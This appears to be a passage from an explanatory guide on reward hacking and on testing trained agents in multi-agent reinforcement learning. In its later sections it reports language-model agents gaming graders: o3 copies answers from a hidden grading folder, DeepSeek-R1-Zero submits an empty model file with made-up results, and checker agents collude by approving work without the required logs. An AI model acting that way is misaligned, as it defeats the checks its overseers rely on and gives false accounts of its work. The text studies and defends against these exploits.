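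*Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid* (2023) cites a study of German petrol stations in which margins rose by 9% to 28% after stations adopted algorithmic pricing. Such studies usually can't identify why prices rose. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) warns that a test for punishment can miss high prices that arise in another way, so a designer who wants to protect customers should measure prices directly.

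### Inverse reward design as a hedge

Since a designer can't predict every exploit, another option is to make agents cautious when their reward may be wrong. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats the reward a designer writes as evidence about the intended reward, not as its definition. The method assumes that the written reward works well in the training environment, but that the designer may not have thought about other environments.

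Suppose a reward is a weighted sum of features, such as the number of steps on dirt or grass. Let w̃ be the weights that the designer wrote and w the weights that the designer intended. The method assumes that

P(w̃ | w) ∝ exp(β w·φ̃),

where φ̃ gives the average features of the behaviour that w̃ produces in training, and β (unrelated to the guilt weight) represents the designer's skill. Written weights are therefore more likely if they lead to behaviour that the intended weights score highly. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each possible set of intended weights.

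If lava never appears in training, its weight doesn't affect behaviour there, so the weight the designer wrote is no evidence of whether lava is good or bad. In an invented example, each step on dirt gives a robot a reward of −1. The robot can take four steps on dirt and one on lava, or make a detour of eight steps on dirt. Three weights for lava are equally likely.

| Intended weight for lava | Straight route | Detour |
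|---|---|---|
| +10 | 6 | −8 |
| 0 | −4 | −8 |
| −10 | −14 | −8 |
| Average | −4 | −8 |
| Worst case | −14 | −8 |

A robot that maximises the average reward takes the straight route, as it would if the designer had set the weight to 0. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the robot maximise the worst-case reward, which makes it take the detour.

They tested the method on small maps, with dirt and grass in training and 5% lava in the test. The cautious robot entered lava less often than one that took the written reward literally. It also did better when two sensors gave matching readings in training but conflicting readings for lava. Both robots did worse when the reward depended on a program that classified the terrain. The program could classify lava as the target, which misled the literal robot. The cautious robot did worse because its inference relied on behaviour planned in terrain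 the program had classified, so it had more difficulty working out which rewards were uncertain.

This caution would make the robot avoid the unfamiliar terrain even if it were a pot of gold. The original method also needs a reward that is a weighted sum of known features, and it has to solve a planning problem many times. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) presents a more recent method that aims to weaken learning updates wherever the proxy is likely to be far from the true reward.

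Inverse reward design protects against situations that were missing from training, but many exploits in multi-agent systems appear during training. If agents learn during training to let enemy shields grow back, the method's main assumption is already false, and it would treat the shield cycle as something the designer wanted. With several learners, the method may also make agents too cautious, because their co-players keep changing and creating unfamiliar situations.

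### The checks in hindsight

The table applies the checks to the main exploits described so far, all of which were already known. This makes the checks look much better than they would have in advance, when a designer would also have had to investigate many suspicions that turned out to be wrong.

| Exploit | Most useful check | Could it have caught the exploit? (hindsight) |
|---|---|---|
| Racing boat circles to collect power-ups | Loops | Probably |
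| NetHack agents kill monsters near the top of the dungeon | Cheapest route | Probably |
| Pokémon agent stays near moving water | Cheapest route | Possibly, if the designer realised that animations counted as new screens |
| StarCraft agents let enemy shields grow back | Loops | Probably, because the designers could look up how shields work |
| StarCraft agents hand control to the built-in program | Lone exploiter | Possibly, but only if someone watched the behaviour and not just the win rate |
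| Orchestrator starts idle sub-agents | Cheapest route | Probably |
| Reasoning agent leaves the work to the planner | Cheapest route | Partly; it suggests free-riding but not the flaw in the training formula |
| Cleanup agent earns payments without clearing waste | Lone exploiter | Not before training, because the paying agent developed this weakness later |
| Network proposing payments exploits errors in the predicted response | Reduced game | Probably, if the designer solved it exactly |
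| Hiders flee behind a wall | Cheapest route | Probably, because the area had no boundary |
| Hiders trap seekers that can't yet move | Cheapest route | Possibly |
| Hiders push ramps through walls | Lone exploiter | Unlikely, because it depended on an unknown simulator flaw |
| Seekers surf on boxes | None | Unlikely, because it also depended on the hiders' earlier adaptation |
| Doom agent stops monsters from shooting | Lone exploiter | Possibly, if the designer also tested the agent in the real game |
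| PAIRED generator favours the antagonist | Joint gains | Partly; the shared incentive was visible, but not how the generator could tell the agents apart |
| Policy code alters the simulator | Lone exploiter | Probably; Gallego found five ways by instructing a model to cheat |
| Car never joins the motorway | Cheapest route | Probably |
| Riverraid agents hold the plane still | Cheapest route | Unlikely, because the designers would have had to know about the bug |
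| Pricing agents keep prices high | Joint gains, reduced game | Probably for patient agents with memory, but a reduced game would miss the memoryless ones |

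## Testing trained agents and repairing the design

After training, the designer must check whether the agents' strategies match the intended objective. The tests below start with the agents' training conditions, then vary the random seed used in training, the environment and the co-players.

### Reward, held-out measure and recorded episodes

The designer saves a copy of the agents' policies, called a checkpoint, at regular intervals during training. The designer runs each checkpoint for a batch of episodes without random exploration and records both the reward and the held-out measure. If the reward keeps rising while the measure falls, the agents have probably found an exploit. One early comparison isn't enough, because the two may diverge only later, as they did in Riverraid.

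A measure based on people's judgements can also be wrong. Muslimani and colleagues warn that their alignment score may mislead a designer if the preferences people state don't reflect what they really believe. Having the same person rank some episodes twice, or having a second person rank them, gives some idea of how reliable the rankings are.

The designer also has to watch episodes, because metrics miss problems that nobody thought to measure. The StarCraft agents that handed control to the built-in program, for example, had an excellent win rate. A random sample shows what the agents usually do. Exploits are most likely to show up in the episodes with the highest reward and in those just after a sudden rise in reward, so some of these are worth adding. Reading about other people's exploits is a poor substitute, since Dharna and colleagues found that such stories mostly circulate informally.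 Of the 26 they collected, 16 were newly documented.

### Several random seeds

A random seed is the number that starts a program's random-number generator. It affects the agents' initial policies and which actions they try, so training again with another seed shows how much the result depended on chance. When several agents learn together, chance can determine which equilibrium they reach.

The designer should look at each run separately. If half the runs of the harvest game end in mutual restraint and half in mutual grabbing, the total harvest averages 4, although no run produced 4. A few successful runs are weak evidence that a design is reliable. If a design fails in one run out of five, five runs will all succeed about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). It takes 14 runs to bring the chance that all of them succeed below 5%.

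Repeated runs test the design, but the designer will usually use only one set of trained agents, and those agents still have to pass the other tests.

### A changed environment

Agents that do well on one map may have learned a strategy that works only there. The designer can test for this by changing the layout, the supply of resources, the number of agents or the length of an episode, preferably one at a time so that the cause of any failure is clear.

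*Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) describes a method that selects environments likely to reveal what is wrong with a reward. In tests with a simulated designer, the method led to better rewards than choosing environments at random or choosing difficult ones. One of the most useful environments was a nearly empty road with two human-driven cars. It would have been easy by a standard difficulty rating, but the reward led the autonomous car to crash there.

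### Unfamiliar co-players

Changing the co-players also changes each agent's environment. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) uses this to create a large set of tests. Each test combines a game the agents trained on with a background population of bots that were absent from training. The agents can't learn during the test, and their score is their average return, excluding the bots' returns.

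Melting Pot had 21 games for between two and sixteen players, and about 85 test scenarios of three kinds:

- In resident mode, the tested agents outnumber the bots. This shows whether their cooperation survives a few strangers.
- In visitor mode, the bots outnumber the tested agents, which may have to follow other players' conventions.
- In universalisation mode, every player is a copy of the same trained agent. This shows what would happen if everyone behaved like that agent.

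Leibo and colleagues give the example of a company that makes self-driving cars. It can't know whether its cars will be a small minority on the road or the majority, so they need to cope with both.

The bots were learning agents too, but they were easier to train than the agents under test because their rewards could use information that players never see. The researchers also used a few lines of code to combine simple behaviours. For example, one bot in Cleanup cleaned only when other players did.

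The researchers tested three learning methods, training each agent for a billion steps per game. They also trained prosocial versions, in which all the players shared their reward. In two coordination games, the prosocial versions of two methods earned about as much as the selfish versions when playing with their training partners, but did worse with unfamiliar bots, scoring closer to random play. The prosocial agents had practised only with cooperators, so uncooperative bots could exploit them.

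Although prosocial training was sometimes worse, in Cleanup only the prosocial agents learned policies that did significantly better than random play. Leibo and colleagues conclude that agents need to adapt their level of selfishness to the situation.

Universalisation tests, in which every player is a copy of one agent, revealed a different problem. In a game where players carry molecules to keep two chemical cycles running, one method did well in training and with unfamiliar bots but badly in these tests, because some agents had specialised and depended on others to do the rest. Specialisation is acceptable in a permanent team with fixed roles, but a fleet in which any robot may replace any other needs agents that can take over one another's work.

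The same tests can show side effects on outsiders. Leibo and colleagues measured the bots' returns and found that the bots generally did better alongside prosocial agents. A designer who measured only the tested agents' returns would miss this benefit.

These results come from one training run per method in each game, so luck could explain some of the differences between methods. They still clearly show that a high score with training partners may not carry over to other partners.

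### From symptom to first repair

The table gives a likely cause for each pattern of results and the first repair to try.

| Symptom | Likely cause | First repair |
|---|---|---|
| Reward rises, the held-out measure falls, and the simulator works as described | Reward | Change the term that the agents are collecting |
| Reward rises, and recordings show something the rules should prevent | Environment | Correct the rule or the simulator |
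| Reward and measure are both low, but the agents could earn more by changing together | Equilibrium | Change the starting policies, exploration or shaping potential |
| Each agent does best by acting against the group | Reward | Add a tax or payment, or make rewards depend on how others fare |
| One agent works while the others do nothing useful | Reward | Reward each agent for the difference it makes |
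| Some seeds succeed and others fail | Equilibrium | Make the intended action a better reply to partners that are still exploring |
| Agents fail on new maps | Environment | Vary the maps in training, then check that the reward covers what is new |
| Agents fail with new co-players | Equilibrium | Train with more varied co-players |
| All the numbers are good, but people object to the recordings | Held-out measure | Restate the intended objective and choose a new measure |

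Agents that earn low reward may have reached a bad equilibrium, or they may need more training. To find out which, the designer can repeat the lone-exploiter check on the trained agents. If the exploiter soon earns much more reward, the agents had not reached an equilibrium.

The diagnosis is easier to check if the designer makes one repair at a time. A designer who changes the reward, the map and the learning rate together will not know which change to keep if the agents improve.

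### A training log

In an invented example, two warehouse robots earn 1 point each time one of them sets down a parcel at the correct door. An episode lasts 200 steps. The held-out measure is the number of parcels at their correct doors when the episode ends.

| Training episodes | Reward | Parcels delivered | Reward per parcel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 9 | 9 | 1.0 |
| 20,000 | 17 | 16 | 1.1 |
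| 30,000 | 34 | 14 | 2.4 |
| 40,000 | 96 | 8 | 12 |
| 50,000 | 171 | 3 | 57 |

The reward and the number of deliveries rise together up to 20,000 episodes. The reward then doubles while deliveries fall from 16 to 14. A designer who saw only the reward would keep the last checkpoint, which delivers 3 parcels.

The robots are earning plenty of reward, so this isn't the low-reward equilibrium in the table. The designer watches the checkpoint from 30,000 episodes, where the figures first separate clearly, and sees a robot pick up a parcel it has just delivered and set it down again. The simulator is working properly. Robots need to be able to pick up delivered parcels in case one blocks a door, so the designer should change the reward and keep that action available.

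The repair is to deduct 1 point whenever a robot picks up a delivered parcel, so that setting it down again only returns the point. Without discounting, the total reward then equals the number of parcels at their doors at the end, so any remaining gap between the two columns would point to another fault.

It's safer to train new robots from scratch with the corrected reward than to stop at 20,000 episodes and use that checkpoint. By then the robots had already begun to exploit the original reward by repeating deliveries, and they would probably do so more often if they kept learning. Choosing the checkpoint would also mean using the held-out measure to select the agents, so the designer would need a new measure for the final decision.

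### Repeated patches can fit one algorithm

Most designers repeat this cycle many times. In 2021, Knox and colleagues knew of no research into how such trial and error affects a reward. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues studied 30 people with reinforcement learning experience, most of them doctoral students.

Each participant had an hour to train a single agent in a small grid world with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. The goal is to spend as many of the 200 steps as possible not hungry. Participants chose a learning algorithm, its settings and a reward for each of the four combinations of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

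For 53% of the participants, the final reward failed to express the task. When food and water were in neighbouring corners, 83% of the rewards worked, but only 47% worked when they were in opposite corners. One participant gave the agent 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, a state that seemed fairly good. The best policy under that reward was to stay at the water and keep drinking. Most participants judged how good each state was on its own, and only 30% mentioned that rewards add up over time.

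Booth and colleagues also used three standard algorithms to test every reward the participants had tried. They counted a final reward as overfitted if one of the same person's earlier rewards did clearly better with at least one algorithm. Of the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and ended with one that worked at least in the easier layout, 15 (68%) had overfitted. One of these 15 abandoned a reward that, with one algorithm, kept the agent fed for about 28 steps per episode. With the same algorithm, the final reward kept it fed for about 0.2 steps.

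This definition is broad because it doesn't check whether the final reward was better with the participant's own algorithm and settings, so some participants may have made a bad last choice. A separate experiment provides stronger evidence. Booth and colleagues trained agents on 5,196 rewards and ranked the rewards by how well the agents did. When they changed the discount factor or the learning rate, the new ranking was almost unrelated to the old one, with rank correlations between 0.04 and 0.12 (1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship).

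A reward that has been patched ten times may therefore work only with the algorithm and settings used to test the patches. After several patches, it makes sense to compare the current reward with earlier ones, using a second algorithm and a measure that wasn't used to design the patches. The study had only one learner and one small task. With several learners, each patch also changes how the co-players behave, which probably makes overfitting harder to notice.

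### Language-model agents and their graders

An agent that can run commands and open files may exploit the test itself. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) measured how often 13 language models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek did this. Each model worked alone. All of them date from 2024 or 2025, so the rates don't describe the newest systems.

The main tasks involve processing data, searching logs, speeding up a program and rebuilding a damaged dataset. Each has six steps, which an agent can do separately or as a chain. All the tasks can be solved without exploits. A program outside the agent's workspace checks the result, and a second, rule-based check searches the record of commands and files for exploits. An agent can therefore get the right answer and still fail the second check.

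In one run, OpenAI's o3 had to find certain entries in a large log. It found a folder of grading data that the task didn't mention and copied the answers from there. In another, DeepSeek-R1-Zero had to train and evaluate a model. It read the program that checked submissions, saw that the program never opened the model file, and submitted an empty file with made-up results.

Exploit rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. DeepSeek-V3, which shares R1-Zero's architecture and initial training, had a rate of 0.6%. R1-Zero's later training relied on reinforcement learning, while V3's relied mainly on imitating examples. The difference in exploit rates suggests that reinforcement learning encourages exploits, but the two models' later training differed in other ways.

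Thaman then made the environment harder to exploit.

| Change to the environment | Exploit rate |
|---|---|
| None | 6.5% |
| Vary file names or add codes that must carry through the work | 5.2% |
| Verify each step | 4.4% |
| Limit the files an agent can read | 4.1% |
| Protect the grader and check the format of answers strictly | 3.8% |
| All four | 0.8% |

Agents solved about as many tasks with all four changes (82.8%) as without them (83.2%). The plain average of the 13 models' separate cheating rates is about 4.6%, not 6.5%, so the relative reduction is more informative than the starting figure. Each change made cheating harder or less useful without altering the models, much as a boundary wall stopped the hiders from fleeing.

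Low exploit rates on ordinary tasks didn't guarantee low rates on harder ones. When honest work took more steps but the shortcuts stayed the same, Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate rose from 0% to 1.8% and R1-Zero's from 13.9% to 22.3%. Sonnet's increase alone could be due to chance, but rates rose for all 13 models. Exploits also became much more common in chains of five steps, the shortest length that included work the agent couldn't check itself.

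Reading a model's reasoning helps detect exploits but misses some. Among models that showed their reasoning, 72% of exploits came with an explicit justification, in which the model often described the exploit as a sensible way to save time.

### Training agents not to approve unchecked work

A designer may use one agent to check another, but the checker can also behave in ways the designer didn't intend. *PROVE* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) studies pairs of agents that work together for ten episodes. In each episode, both agents solve a task and then accept or reject the other's work. The rule is to accept only after receiving the complete log of how the other agent did it. The paper also cites an August 2026 finding by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation were trying to make its scorer pass unsolvable tasks.

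In the main version of the game, the messages are too short to include a log, so an agent that follows the rule must always reject. But the game scores each verdict by whether the other agent's work was correct, which it is 87% of the time. A correct verdict earns 10 points, so accepting earns 8.7 on average and rejecting earns 1.3. The agents keep notes between episodes, and after being told several times that a rejection was wrong, they find reasons to relax the rule. Luo and colleagues call it collusion when both agents accept without the logs, even if neither intends to deceive.

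An extra penalty for accepting bad work is a fragile remedy. Suppose a correct verdict earns 1, a wrong rejection costs 1, and a wrong acceptance costs 1 + λ. If the other agent is right with probability p, accepting without evidence earns more whenever

λ < (4p − 2)/(1 − p).

The penalty λ has to be larger when the agents are better at their tasks. It has to exceed about 11 at p = 0.87 and 36 at p = 0.95.

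PROVE instead trains the agents with a reward that depends on the evidence:

| | Accept | Reject |
|---|---|---|
| Complete log received, work correct | +1 | −1 |
| Complete log received, work wrong | −1 | +1 |
| Complete log not received | −1 | 0 |

Without the log, rejecting always earns more reward than accepting, however reliable the other agent is. An agent that rejects everything earns less than one that obtains logs and judges them correctly, so the reward doesn't encourage blanket rejection. A simple program checks whether the log arrived. The agents still see the game's misleading feedback, but it no longer determines which behavior training reinforces.

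The method rewards each message, verdict and note for the outcome it affects. It also rewards agents for solving their own tasks, because the same model both solves tasks and checks work, and training it only to check could make it worse at solving. After four rounds of training, agents with this extra reward solved 86.7% of their tasks, compared with 80.8% for agents without it.

Luo and colleagues trained the open model Qwen3.6-27B on 192 interactions of six episodes each. They then tested it on ten new task sequences of ten episodes, whose logs were too long to send.

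| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes in which both agents accept without the log | 65.0% | 1.0% |
| Single verdicts that accept without the log | 72.5% | 5.5% |
| Agents' own tasks solved | 87.0% | 87.0% |

The ten models in an earlier study of the same game colluded in between 14% and 85% of episodes. Choosing a more capable model didn't solve the problem, since Claude Opus 4.6 solved the most tasks but colluded in 82% of episodes. Comparing these models with the PROVE agents isn't entirely fair, because only the PROVE agents had trained for this game.

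Luo and colleagues also tested the trained agents with a reworded rule and with different message limits, and the agents colluded in at most 1.7% of episodes. When the co-player was an untrained agent that accepted freely, the trained agent accepted without the log in 8.5% of its verdicts, so the improvement didn't depend on a trained partner.

The result was less complete when messages were long enough to carry the log. By a strict check, the trained agents still accepted without the log in 35% of their verdicts. A more lenient check reduced the figure to 21%, because many of the logs counted as missing had arrived almost complete or in a slightly different format. Even 21% is too high if the designer needs every approval to rest on evidence.

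The study covers one environment and only pairs of agents, and it reports a single training run of the full method rather than runs with several seeds. The method also needs a rule whose evidence a program can verify. A rule such as "accept only well-argued work" would need a judge, which the agents might learn to please. Finally, the method needs a record that the agents can't alter, for which Luo and colleagues suggest signed tool outputs or logs that agents can add to but not edit.

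### Deciding whether to accept the agents

A reasonable decision to accept trained agents rests on the following evidence:

- The agents reach a pass mark that the designer set before seeing the results, on a measure that guided neither training nor repairs.
- People have watched ordinary, high-reward and failed episodes and can explain how the agents earn their reward.
- Other training runs give similar results, and the designer has reported the worst run as well as the average.
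- The agents still pass in the environments and with the co-players they are likely to meet, including selfish ones.
- Attempts to exploit the agents or the grader have failed, or have caused only losses that the designer is willing to accept.

Acceptance should apply only to the particular agents tested, under stated conditions. The designer needs to repeat the tests after changing the model, the reward, the tools or the co-players, or after letting the agents continue learning. The pass mark also has to reflect the harm a failure would do. One failure in a hundred episodes may be acceptable for a team of agents playing a game, but not for a fleet of cars if the failure is a crash.

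Passing a test doesn't rule out rare failures. If 300 independent episodes contain no exploit, the true rate could still be close to 1%, because an agent with a 1% rate would show no exploits in about one of every 20 such batches. At that rate, a system running 10,000 episodes a day would produce about 100 exploits daily. The 0% rates in Thaman's benchmark have the same limitation, since his 95% confidence intervals for those models extend to about 1.3%.

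Tests on small teams don't show how large teams will behave either, because a failure that needs fifty agents won't appear in a test with two. Zhang reports that Moonshot AI describes a version of Kimi with up to 300 sub-agents and 4,000 coordinated steps, far beyond the scale of most open academic tests. The tests also can't show that the held-out measure captures everything the designer cares about. If nobody thought to count damaged parcels, two robots that throw parcels at the right door will pass.
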